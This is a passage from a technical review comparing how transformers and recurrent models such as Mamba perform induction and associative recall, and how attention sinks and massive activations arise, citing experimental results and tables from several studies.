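The first step also depends on how the model encodes position. Wang and Sato trained two-layer models on 128-token sequences and tested them on 256-token sequences. In the model with absolute encodings, which give every position its own vector, the previous-token head had an average attention score of 0.55 over the first 128 tokens but 0.20 over all 256. With a simple relative encoding, the scores were 0.95 and 0.93. The absolute model has to learn a separate link from each position to the one before it, and those links get weaker later in the sequence. The relative model learns one link for "one token back" and uses it at every position. However,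 it learns this link through the tokens it sees in training, so Wang and Sato expect its induction to fail on unfamiliar tokens.

### Three layers without positional encodings

In a NoPE transformer, no first-layer head can single out the previous token, so the circuit cannot begin there. However, a first-layer head that averages all tokens up to each position does provide a weak signal. In the example, C makes up 1/4 of the average at the 3, 1/6 at the 9 and 1/8 at the 1, so a second-layer head could select the 3 by attending to the value with the largest share of C. But in a text with 32 pairs, if the query matches the 16th, the shares are 1/32 at the right value and 1/34 at the next, a difference so small that it is hard to use.

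Wang and Sato prove that three layers are enough. The first layer recovers each token's absolute position from the causal mask, which the theorem by Kazemnejad and colleagues shows is possible. The other two layers can then implement the ordinary circuit, with the previous-token head in the second layer and the induction head in the third. Neither the proof nor the theorem covers training. A model that learned this solution might also have the trouble with late positions, because it would again rely on absolute positions.

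Arora and colleagues accidentally gave every architecture absolute position embeddings, then compared two-layer models with and without them. At a width of 256 (the size of the residual stream), the attention model's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 5.62 percent without the embeddings. Choosing one of the 32 values in the prompt at random would give 3.1 percent. The recurrent models generally did better without the embeddings. The attention model's failure fits the idea that attention without positional encodings (NoPE) needs a third layer, though a failed training run cannot prove that two are too few.

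### Where small models store the pair

For their main experiment, Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models from scratch on about 100,000 sequences. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, and each sequence contained 32 key-value pairs and one query. They tried a range of widths and learning rates and measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct value.

They then replaced the key in the prompt, so that the C before the 3 became some other letter and the answer was no longer recoverable. Next, they patched in the activation from the intact prompt at a single position, just before the second layer. Where the patch brings the answer back shows what the first layer has already done:

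- At the value (the 3), the first layer has already moved the key's identity there, as in the transformer circuit.
- At the query (the last C), the first layer has already done the whole lookup.
- At the key itself, the second layer does all the work.

At width 256 the probabilities of the correct answer, in percent, were:

| Architecture | Intact prompt | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
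|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, Hyena uses long convolutions, and DeltaNet is the ungated predecessor of Gated DeltaNet. Two more architectures, H3 and BaseConv, failed to learn the task.

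In attention and Based, restoring the value position recovered everything, while restoring any other position recovered nothing. Based has no previous-token head, so its convolution must tie the key to the value before linear attention does the lookup. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, only the query position mattered, so the first layer finds the answer without the second. Tests of one-layer models confirmed this. Mamba was 96 percent accurate with one layer and 91 percent with two, while one-layer attention and Based failed.

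By this test, most of the recurrent models do not perform induction. But the test applied patches between layers, so it could not show what happens within a layer.

### Inside Mamba's layer

A Mamba layer mixes tokens first with a convolution over four tokens and then with the recurrence. Arora and colleagues suspected that the convolution performs the same function as the previous-token head, and tested this by shortening it. Mamba learned associative recall when the convolution was at least two tokens wide, but failed when it was one token wide, and so had no access to the previous token, or when it was removed.

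They then repeated the patching experiment inside the layer, restoring the output of the convolution at one position at a time. Ten of their Mamba models had learned the task to a useful degree. In one, the convolution moved the key's information to the value, as expected, though in the second layer. In the other nine, the first layer's convolution moved it to the *next key*. In the example, the information that C goes with 3 first comes together at the F. A four-token filter can do this, because its output there is

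$$\tilde{x}_F=w_0\,x_F+w_1\,x_3+w_2\,x_C+w_3\,x_2,$$

which includes both the 3 and the C. The recurrence stores the pair in its state at that point and retrieves it when the second C arrives.

This delay does not seem necessary. Mamba learned the task with a filter only two tokens wide, which cannot reach from the F back to the C. The models with wider filters could have tied the pair at the 3 but mostly did not. Arora and colleagues call the arrangement unusual and do not explain it.

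### Pairs that are not adjacent

In associative recall, a key is always right next to its value, which is ideal for a short fixed filter. In real text, the distance between related words varies. After "John had chicken and Mary had pork", for example, a model may have to identify who ate the chicken, and any number of words could separate the name from the food.

Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, associative treecall. A random grammar generates strings with a hidden tree structure, in which the last symbol of each group is the parent of the others. The model has to name the parent of a queried symbol from the string. The distance between a symbol and its parent varies, so the model can't solve the task by always choosing the symbol at a fixed offset.

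Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on treecall, and the patching results mostly repeated those from associative recall. Surprisingly, Mamba still learned the task this time when Arora and colleagues removed its convolution, giving the correct answer a probability of 93.4 percent at width 256, compared with 92.2 percent for Based. Restoring the *value* position now recovered most of the answer. So without its convolution, Mamba used the recurrence in the first layer to tie child to parent and the second layer to look up the pair, which is the same layout as in a transformer but with different components.

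This is better evidence for universality than the behaviour alone, because the two-layer solution appeared in a network with no attention heads once a shortcut was gone. Treecall is a less clean test because its grammar makes some pairings more likely than others, so the models can partly memorise the answers and still do fairly well after the key is replaced. When Arora and colleagues held some pairings back from training, the attention model was 95.6 percent accurate on familiar pairings and 68.1 percent on new ones. The patching results were largely the same for both, which suggests that the models used the same mechanism for familiar and new pairings.

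### The same delay in a pretrained model

All of these models were tiny and trained on a single task. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) mainly compares learned features, but it also applies path patching to Mamba-130M, a 24-layer language model trained on ordinary text. Path patching replaces one activation and lets the change reach the output only along chosen routes. The prompts were random sequences of the form A B ... A, with the two As 8 to 128 tokens apart.

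They first took one layer at a time and replaced its recurrent state just before the second A with the state from a prompt that had a different token in place of B. In layer 17, this lowered the model's raw score for B by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance. A drop of 8 divides the odds of B by about 3,000. In layer 20, the drop was only 0.7 to 2.0. The paper describes the other layers as mostly irrelevant, although at the two longest distances, replacing the state in layer 12 lowered the score by about 2, more than in layer 20.

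Next, they looked for the token at which the pair enters layer 17's state by patching the output of the convolution:

| Position patched | Drop in the score for B |
|---|---|
| First A | 0.0 |
| B | at most 0.01 |
| Token after B | 9.1 to 16.8 |

Just before the convolution, changing A mattered at A's position and changing B mattered at B's, so the convolution moves both to the token after B. Arora and colleagues found the pair at this same position in nine of their ten small models. Wang and colleagues also saw the delay in a preliminary look at a name-identification task, so it is not limited to random sequences. They do not know what causes it.

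The agreement is reassuring because the two studies differ in training data, model size and patching method, but both concern the original Mamba. Arora and colleagues found that DeltaNet also did the whole lookup in one layer, but they patched inside the layer only in Mamba. No one has yet tested whether the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5 and Olmo Hybrid write pairs one token late.

### How far the algorithm is the same

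Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, but they compared the circuits by inspection and did not measure their similarity. Arora and colleagues reached a similar view after looking inside the layer. They first treated storage at the value as the mark of induction, and Mamba failed that test. They then decided that Mamba does perform induction because it meets a two-stage definition, in which the model ties the value to its key and then uses the key to retrieve it.

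The wider definition still rules out some solutions. Widening it after seeing the results is a reason for suspicion, since a broad enough definition would cover any model that solves the task. But this one excludes a model that finds the earlier C, works out its position, and then reads the next token, because nothing would connect the 3 to the C until the query arrived. It also excludes relying on memorised pairings, as the treecall models partly did. The patching experiments show that Mamba joins the pair soon after it appears, well before the query, so it does not use the first of these solutions.

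The definition doesn't specify how the pair is stored. A transformer keeps it as a separate item, while Mamba merges it with all the others in its fixed-size state. Arora and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that this kind of one-layer retrieval has a lower capacity as texts get longer, and they see the gap between 90.3 and 100 percent as a sign of it. Two models can therefore share an algorithm at this level of description and still fail on different inputs.

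The difference in timing can also mislead anyone studying these models. Someone who knew the transformer circuit and patched the input to Mamba's state at B would measure an effect of about 0.01. They would probably conclude that layer 17 has nothing to do with induction, when it is the most important layer. The two stages can fairly be called "the same algorithm", but measurements that find them in a transformer may miss them in Mamba.

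### Learning to recall

Some of the gap between Mamba and attention may come from training. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports more than 3,000 training runs, many on a harder version of associative recall with several queries per sequence. Attention worked across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena had close to zero accuracy at most rates and nearly perfect accuracy within a narrow window, which an earlier study's coarser search could miss. With a finer search, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width, where earlier work had reported that it struggled.

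The network's shape also mattered. On a task that requires copying a whole string, a 12-layer Mamba with 80 million parameters scored 0 percent. Enlarging it to 150 million parameters raised the score to 16 percent when the depth was doubled, and to 100 percent when the model was made wider instead. A wider model has a larger state, so it can store more. A comparison that matches parameters by adding layers will therefore understate what Mamba can do.

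Okpekpe and Orvieto also disagree with Arora and colleagues about the convolution. Their one-layer results were:

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 2% |
| Softmax attention with a convolution | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |

The attention results support the account above. Adding a convolution to the keys or the values alone was enough, so a softmax layer needs no previous-token head if a convolution serves the same function. But the last row conflicts with the finding that Mamba cannot learn associative recall without its convolution. The two studies use different versions of the task, and in Arora and colleagues' version, keys and values come from separate vocabularies. Their convolution-free models may also have failed to train because the window of good learning rates is so narrow. Okpekpe and Orvieto measured accuracy and did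 not patch, so it is unclear how their model links keys to values. It may use the recurrence itself, since each new token changes how much of the stored past remains. Mamba usually relies on the short convolution, but other parts of the model may be able to replace it.

Training dynamics give weaker evidence about the mechanism. In transformers with two or more layers, induction heads form fairly suddenly, as the loss curve shows a bump and in-context learning improves sharply. Okpekpe and Orvieto looked for the same pattern in one-layer models. Hyena improved smoothly. The attention model showed a bump but no gain in accuracy, which they interpret as a failed attempt to form induction heads. Mamba also showed a bump, but it solved the task. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the recurrent models' dynamics as unlike the formation of induction heads. Since a bump appears both in a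 model that solves the task and in one that doesn't, it is poor evidence for or against an induction circuit.

In Okpekpe and Orvieto's tests, DeltaNet was the only recurrent model as robust to the learning rate as attention. They suspect that this is because it has no decay factor, which in Mamba makes the training signal from distant tokens fade. Gated DeltaNet, the version in current hybrids, restores a decay factor, so it may not be as robust. DeltaNet was less steady in Arora and colleagues' experiments, where its best probability was 85.3 percent at width 64, 55.5 percent at 128 and 84.8 percent at 256. The dip at 128 looks more like a training problem than a lack of capacity, so it is risky to infer from one failed run that an architecture lacks a mechanism.

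### Position biases in recall

Pretrained recurrent models and transformers also recall well from similar positions in the prompt. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested four transformers and three models that they class as state-space models: Mamba-130M, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma-9B. They repeated one anchor token several times with random tokens in between, ended the prompt with the anchor, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each earlier token coming next. Averaging over 5,000 random prompts removed the influence of particular words.

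All seven models favoured the tokens that had followed the anchor before, as induction predicts. The strength of this effect depended on where the earlier occurrence was in the prompt. Mistral favoured recent occurrences and Falcon3-Mamba favoured early ones, while Gemma's preference shifted with the number of repetitions. No pattern separated the transformers from the recurrent models. A state that only faded with time would favour recent tokens, so fading alone does not explain the Falcon3-Mamba result.

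A second experiment required the model to match two tokens. The prompt contained five short episodes separated by 200 random tokens. Each episode had its own context token, the shared anchor and its own target. The prompt ended with one of the context tokens and the anchor, so matching the anchor alone would leave five candidate targets. The transformers and RecurrentGemma mostly gave the correct target the highest probability. The two Mamba models were less reliable, especially for episodes near the end. RecurrentGemma also has local attention layers, so its success is only weak evidence about recurrence.

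For the transformers, Bajaj and colleagues traced the effect to induction heads. They ablated the 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads with the highest induction scores in each model and compared this with ablating the same number of random heads. Ablating induction heads weakened recall more in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The median difference was only 0.000035, but the probabilities were often only around 0.001. The effect was clearest in Llama when they ablated 100 heads.

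Recurrent models have no such heads, so Bajaj and colleagues instead ablated the channels that contributed most to recall. Removing a small fraction of them caused a similar decline. This suggests that recall depends on a small part of the network in both kinds of model, but it does not show whether those channels link the items in each pair, look them up, or do both. Patching the channels at the token after each value, where the smaller Mamba models store the pair, would help separate linking from lookup.

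## Attention sinks and massive activations

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token. Many tokens in ordinary text have none, but the head's attention weights must still sum to one. In trained transformers, most of that weight usually goes to the first token, whatever it is, which makes that token an attention sink. The first token often also has a massive activation, a value in the residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than neighbouring values. Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but some changes to the architecture remove one and leave the other.

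### Where the surplus weight goes

Suppose a head can see 64 tokens and none of them matches its query, so every score is 0. Each token gets 1/64 of the weight, and the head adds the average of 64 unrelated values to the residual stream. Now let the first token score 8 while the others stay at 0. Its share of the weight is

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+63}=0.979 .$$

If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head now writes almost nothing. The sink's score acts as a threshold that another token's score must exceed to take more weight than the sink. A real match with a score of 12 would still take 98 percent of the weight, so the head can work normally when there is one.

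Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as most queries, so the first token still gets high attention scores.

### How researchers measure a sink

For each head, Gu and colleagues average the weight that all $T$ tokens give to the first one,

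$$\bar a_1=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_{t,1},$$

and count the share of heads in which this average exceeds 0.3. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, call this share the sink ratio. On natural text it is 99 percent in Llama 3 8B, 92 percent in Llama 2 7B and 77 percent in GPT-2 XL.

Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They fix the text length, usually at 64 tokens, because the measure depends on length. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens gives the first token an average weight of 0.07. Over 8 tokens, the same head gives it an average of 0.34 and would count as a sink head.

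Other studies report the sink mass, the average weight on the first token across all heads. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. If every head in a model gave the first token 0.25, the sink mass would be 25 percent and the sink ratio zero. If half the heads in another model gave it 0.35 and the rest gave it nothing, the sink mass would be 17.5 percent and the sink ratio 50 percent.

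### How a massive activation produces a sink

Sun and colleagues traced how massive activations usually arise and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLPs write extreme values into a few channels of the first token's residual stream. The following layers add comparatively little to those channels, so the values persist until a late layer cancels them by writing roughly opposite values.

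In between, each attention layer reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, in which every vector has the same length. With four channels and a length of 2, a first token of (1000, 2, −1, 3) becomes (2.000, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006). Another first token, (1000, −3, 2, 1), becomes (2.000, −0.006, 0.004, 0.002). The two normalized vectors are nearly identical, so the first token's key is almost the same in every text, and a head can learn queries that match it.

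In each of seven models, over 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary developed a massive activation when placed in the first position. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer always applies the same linear map to it. In these models, that map turns it toward the direction that the early MLP amplifies.

### Changing the positional encoding

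A sink at the first position looks like an effect of positional encoding, but it appears under every encoding that Gu and colleagues tried. They trained models of about 60 million parameters from scratch on 5 billion tokens, changing only the encoding:

| Encoding | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Fixed absolute | 32.7% | 3.74 |
| Learned absolute | 33.1% | 3.79 |
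| Relative, as in T5 | 35.5% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi, a fixed penalty for distance | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.2% | 3.73 |

The T5-style model trained badly, so its sink ratio is hard to interpret. The other five learned about equally well and all had sinks, with slightly more in the NoPE model than in the RoPE model. Their ratios are far below Llama's, but sinks grow with training. In a 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained, the ratio rose from 46 percent at 100 billion tokens to 63 percent at 200 billion.

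In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) took models already trained with RoPE and rotated the first token's key as if it stood at a random later position in a 64-token text. The sink ratio barely changed in Llama 2 7B (93.1 to 92.7 percent), Llama 3.2 3B (92.2 to 91.3), Qwen2 7B (81.7 to 79.3) and Pythia 1B (73.4 to 75.5). The test was uninformative for the fifth model, Mistral 7B, because it had almost no sink once they left out the start marker.

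They changed only the key, so queries may still contribute something positional, but the result fits the idea that heads find the sink by its content. Barbero and colleagues found that content heads use RoPE's slow pairs, and the slowest pair rotates by less than a hundredth of a radian over 63 positions.

The first token differs from the others in these models because it attends only to itself. When Kiya and colleagues made the 16th token attend only to itself in every layer, a second sink appeared there. The sink ratio at that position rose from 1 to 84 percent in Llama 2, from 0 to 74 percent in Llama 3.2, from 0 to 51 percent in Qwen2 and from 0 to 47 percent in Pythia. The effect was again weak in Mistral, where the ratio rose from 4 to 15 percent. The causal mask, which lets a NoPE model recover position, is therefore also enough to create a sink in most of these models.

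The start marker can produce a sink away from the first position. When Kiya and colleagues swapped it with the 16th token in Llama 2, a sink appeared at the marker's new position and the original sink stayed at the front.

GPT-2 builds its sink differently. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's starting vector, and its queries include a learned bias $b_Q$, which is the same for every token. Part of each attention score is therefore

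$$b_Q\cdot W_K x_s ,$$

where $x_s$ is the vector of the token being read and $W_K$ produces its key. This part does not depend on which token is reading, so if it is large for the first token, every later token attends there. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that it is indeed large. The first MLP turns the first position vector into massive activations in three channels, and the query bias lines up with those channels.

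Interventions on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 confirmed this. In 40-token texts, tokens in the second half gave the first token 56 percent of their attention on average. Setting the query biases to zero left 45 percent of that effect. Replacing the first position vector with the second left only 3 percent, while deleting the first token's embedding left 99.7 percent. Removing the three channels from the key computation left 65 percent, and removing three random channels changed nothing.

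Other models have sinks without these parts. Llama has no learned position vectors, and many models with sinks have no query biases. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures reach the same behaviour through different circuits. Their result also limits the causal-mask explanation, because when GPT-2's first token is given the wrong position vector, it still attends only to itself, yet the sink nearly vanishes. RoPE and NoPE models have to identify the first token through the mask, but GPT-2 relies on a more direct signal, the learned position vector.

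### Texts that repeat one token

The difference shows up when a text consists of one token repeated. On such texts, Gu and colleagues measured a sink ratio of 62 percent for GPT-2 XL, compared with 77 percent on natural text, and a ratio of zero for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. All four models kept ratios of at least 70 percent on random tokens.

When the input is a single token repeated, all copies have the same residual stream in a RoPE model, so if the first has a massive activation, the others have it too and none stands out. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, so its first token remains distinct. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in attention maps, where GPT-2 kept its sink but Llama 2 and BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, lost theirs.

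Kiya and colleagues then inserted one different token into the repeated text. In Llama 3.2, massive activations and sinks appeared on the identical tokens before it and subsided after it. They take this to mean that a token develops a massive activation when its attention output contains only one value vector. The pattern was consistent in three of their five models, but in Mistral and Pythia it was weaker and depended on the choice of tokens.

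### Changing the attention weights

If sinks exist because attention weights must sum to one, they should disappear when that constraint is removed. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The sink ratio fell from 18.2 to 0.4 percent. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, the ratio was 30.2 percent, so sinks depend on the normalization rather than the exponential. In models with 1 billion parameters, the ratio was 45.1 percent with softmax and 2.5 percent with the unnormalized sigmoid, at almost the same loss (3.07 and 3.10). Unnormalized weights are not shares of attention, so to measure the ratio they rescaled the weights to sum to one before applying the threshold.

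They also kept the softmax and gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the loss did not change. They then replaced the zero value with a fixed non-zero vector and increased its norm. At a norm of 20, the extra key was the sink in only 1.5 percent of heads and the first token was again the sink in 25.9 percent, because training puts surplus attention wherever it adds least to the output.

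OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a simpler version, a learned number $b_h$ for each head in the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{t,s}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d)}{\exp(b_h)+\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)} .$$

This sink logit takes a share of the attention weight but adds nothing to the output. In the example with 64 unmatched tokens, setting $b_h=8$ would leave the tokens a combined 2 percent of the weight.

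*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) compared models trained with and without a sink logit. At 124 million parameters, the sink logit reduced the sink mass on the first token from 6.0 to 0.5 percent, and the first token's value vectors returned to normal length. The logit received 31 percent of the attention. That share grew from 12 percent at 10 million parameters to 54 percent at 350 million, and it was between 34 and 48 percent in the pretrained gpt-oss-20b. Heads in these models still abstain, but an attention grid that includes only the weights on real tokens would not show how often.

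The sink logit also explains Fu and colleagues' odd finding that gpt-oss kept its sink in the repeated-token test. Suppose each copy of the token has the same score as the sink logit. At the first position, the logit and the token each get half the attention weight. At the tenth position, the ten copies together get 10/11. The head's output therefore grows with position even though all the tokens are the same, so later layers can tell the first token from the rest.

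A natural sink is easier to disrupt than a sink logit. Wang added value vectors from unrelated text to the shortest quarter of the value vectors in each head. At a moderate dose, the loss of the 124-million-parameter baseline rose by 0.110, compared with 0.021 for the model with a sink logit. The baseline placed 36 percent of its attention on those short vectors, and the other model placed 20 percent. An experiment that alters the values at a sink can therefore disturb many heads that were writing almost nothing.

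### Gates on the output

An output gate, as in Qwen3.5's softmax layers, leaves the attention weights alone. With $x_t$ for the current token's residual stream, the gated output is

$$\tilde y_t=\sigma(W_g x_t)\odot y_t .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. Since the gate lets a head write nothing, the head should not need a sink.

Qiu and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence, comparing gated and ungated versions of a 15-billion-parameter model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) summarises their results. Giving each head its own gate reduced the sink mass from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations but left the sink mass at 30.1 percent.

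Sun and colleagues varied what the gate depends on. They trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each:

| Gate | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| From the residual stream, one per channel | 4.5% | 202 |
| From the residual stream, one per head | 6.4% | 186 |
| From the residual stream, one for all heads | 31.2% | 316 |
| From the token's starting vector | 31.1% | 1,966 |
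| From the position | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Learned but constant, one per channel | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Learned but constant, one per head | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 throughout, so the models did not need their sinks to predict well. A constant gate scales a head's output equally for every token, so it can't turn the head off for one token and on for the next. A gate computed from the starting vector depends on the current word but not on its context. A gate shared by all heads can't turn off just one of them, so a head with nothing to read still needs a sink. These results suggest that a sink acts as a gate that depends on both the head and the context, and that a model with such a gate doesn't need sinks.

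### Why the gate results disagree

Some smaller studies found that gates left the sink in place:

| Study | Parameters | Where the gate acts | Sink, without and with gate | Largest activation | Sink measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 15B | head output | 46.7% → 4.8% | 1,053 → 94 | mass |
| Sun and colleagues | 7B | head output | 46.0% → 4.5% | 3,818 → 202 | ratio |
| Kim and colleagues | 410M | head output | 8.4% → 1.3% | 320 → 67 | mass |
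| Wang | 124M | each value | 6.0% → 7.1% | not reported | mass |
| Rizwan and colleagues | 1M | head output | 31.6% → 26.1% | 75 → 36 | mass |

The third row comes from Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, who trained models with the Pythia-410M architecture.

The position of the gate explains Wang's result. The gate acts on each value before the head averages them, and it is computed from the value alone, so it is the same for every token that attends to that value. When nothing is relevant to one token, the other values' gates stay open because those values may be relevant to later tokens. The head therefore still has to put its weight on a token that contributes nothing. The gate makes this easier because it can close on the first token's value, whereas in the ungated model the value vector itself had to become short.

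Rizwan and colleagues put the gate in the same place as Qiu and colleagues, so their result needs another explanation. They suggest that their gate had not closed far enough. After 1,500 training steps, its average value was 0.69, compared with the 0.12 that Qiu and colleagues reported. A head cannot use a mostly open gate to write nothing. Their gate halved the largest activation and left most of the sink, much as the constant gates did in the 7-billion-parameter models.

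This explanation is reasonable but untested, since the two models also differ in size, data and length of training. The three ungated runs had sink masses of 46, 9 and 41 percent, so the 5.5-point drop in the average could be chance. The 410-million-parameter result shows that a gate can work in models much smaller than 7 billion parameters. Recording the gate's average value and the sink mass at regular checkpoints during training would show whether the sink fades as the gate closes.

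The sink percentages in the table aren't comparable from row to row. The shared gates left 30.1 percent in one study and 31.2 percent in another, but the first figure is a mass and the second a ratio. Sink mass also depends on text length. In the ungated model of Rizwan and colleagues, it was 31.6 percent on 96 tokens and 12.6 percent on 768, yet the sink rose from about 30 times to about 97 times the share it would get if attention were spread evenly. Comparisons within one study at a fixed text length are safer.

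### Separating sinks from massive activations

The early MLPs, the normalization step and the sink form a chain, which suggests that removing massive activations would remove sinks. It doesn't. Sun and colleagues changed the normalization in their 7-billion-parameter model and, in a separate experiment, the positions that counted toward the training loss:

| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
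|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Extra normalization, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The bounded function acts on each channel separately, so one huge value can't shrink the others. Massive activations were least useful in that model, yet it had the most sinks. The first token was still the sink, but the model must have marked it in some other way. In the last row, most of the sinks are gone, but the largest activation is ten times the baseline.

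Two results from smaller models show that massive activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for an attention sink, though standard transformers usually use them to form one. When Gu and colleagues gave heads an extra key with a zero value, the models still had a sink but no massive activations. In the repeated-token test, Llama has massive activations everywhere but no sink. Measuring only one of the two therefore doesn't show whether a new architecture has removed the other.

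### What causes sinks

In the most common account, softmax normalization causes attention sinks. This account has the best experimental support, because removing the normalization eliminated the sinks, as did giving heads another way to output nothing. Rizwan and colleagues add a test that changes only the training objective. They trained a small transformer to find a value in a text and give it at the end. The sink mass was 31.6 percent when the loss covered every position and 4.9 percent when it covered only the answer, although the model retrieved the value equally well in both cases. With the answer-only loss, most positions had no output to protect from irrelevant values.

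Normalization alone does not make a sink. Sun and colleagues used softmax in all the models they trained, but the sink ratio was 4.1 percent when each head's queries and keys had 8 dimensions and 46.0 percent when they had 128. They argue that a small head has too few dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the others. The run with loss only on late positions also used softmax, and they read it as evidence that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when predicting from nearby words. The training task therefore affects how much a head benefits from abstaining, and the head's size limits how well a sink lets it do so.

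A second account starts from a single early layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that massive activations in Qwen3-4B arise abruptly in layer 7. The normalization before that layer's MLP magnifies the first token more than the others, and the MLP then amplifies it much further. Sinks appear in the next layer. Masking some of the dominant channels before attention weakened the sinks and slightly improved a fine-tuned model's benchmark scores, for example from 53.8 to 54.3 percent on MMLU.

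This describes where the usual mechanism begins, but not why training produces it. The mechanism can also involve more than one layer. Sun and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 7B uses two MLPs. When they replaced all the MLPs with more attention layers, the large values built up gradually and the sink ratio was 73.9 percent. The models with changed normalization had sinks without a burst of large values. Removing the layer's effect in a trained model may weaken its sinks, but a model trained without that effect can develop sinks through another mechanism.

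Kim and colleagues develop a third account, based on training gradients, that they credit to Chen and Yao. The gradient shows how a small change in a vector would affect the loss, and training uses it to update the weights. For the first token's value it is

$$\nabla_{v_1}L=\sum_{t}a_{t,1}\,\delta_t ,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. If a thousand tokens each give the first one half of their attention, and their gradients point the same way, it receives 500 times as much as one of them contributes. In the account, massive activations are a response to this pressure. A plausible reason is that the normalization step divides the gradient by the length of the vector it normalizes, so a longer vector receives a smaller gradient.

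In the ungated 410-million-parameter model, the gradient at the first token's value was 25 times the average for other tokens. With gates, it was 5.7 times the average, and the largest activation was also smaller. This fits the account but doesn't settle it, because the gate also removes the sink, which could affect activations by another route. The model trained with loss only on late positions is harder to reconcile with the account. Its sink ratio was less than a third of the baseline's, so the pressure should have been lower, yet its activations were ten times larger. This doesn't refute the account, because some sinks remained in that model and nobody measured its gradients.

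The three accounts conflict less than they appear to because they explain different things. The normalization account explains why a head benefits from a sink, the early-layer account explains how most transformers make one, and the gradient account is meant to explain why the activations grow so large. Only the normalization account predicts what should happen in a model without softmax.

### Recurrent layers

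A Gated DeltaNet or Mamba layer has no weights that must sum to one. If the current token's query matches nothing in the state, the output can be close to zero. If sinks arise because softmax weights must sum to one, these layers should have no sinks.

The nearest controlled test is on plain linear attention. Gu and colleagues trained one version without normalization, which had a sink ratio of zero, and another that kept the weights positive and divided them by their sum, which had a ratio of 53.7 percent. Both can run with a fixed-size state, so recurrence alone doesn't determine whether a sink forms. The models were small, and their losses of 3.99 and 4.19 were worse than the softmax baseline's 3.73. The ratios also depend on rescaled scores, because linear attention without normalization can have negative weights.

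The evidence on purely recurrent language models is thinner. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite a study of Mamba by Endy and colleagues as a case with little or no sink, but only in a footnote. Mamba could also have a sink that attention measures would not detect. It has a residual stream with normalization, so one token could have an unusually large norm and serve as a constant for later layers. The models with unnormalized attention that Gu and colleagues trained had no massive activations, which counts weakly against this possibility. But those models lacked Mamba's decay and short convolution, and the single-layer account leaves open whether an MLP or its counterpart could produce large values without softmax. A more direct test would be to measure each token's norm after every layer of a pretrained Mamba model, with the first token changed or removed.

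Hybrid models still have softmax layers that could form sinks. Rizwan and colleagues trained a 1-million-parameter hybrid with no positional encoding and with three linear layers before each gated softmax layer. Its two softmax layers had a sink mass of 18.3 percent, and its largest activation was 98, compared with 75 in the plain transformer. But the hybrid never learned the retrieval task, perhaps because its linear layers lacked the delta rule, so its attention heads may have had unusually little information to attend to.

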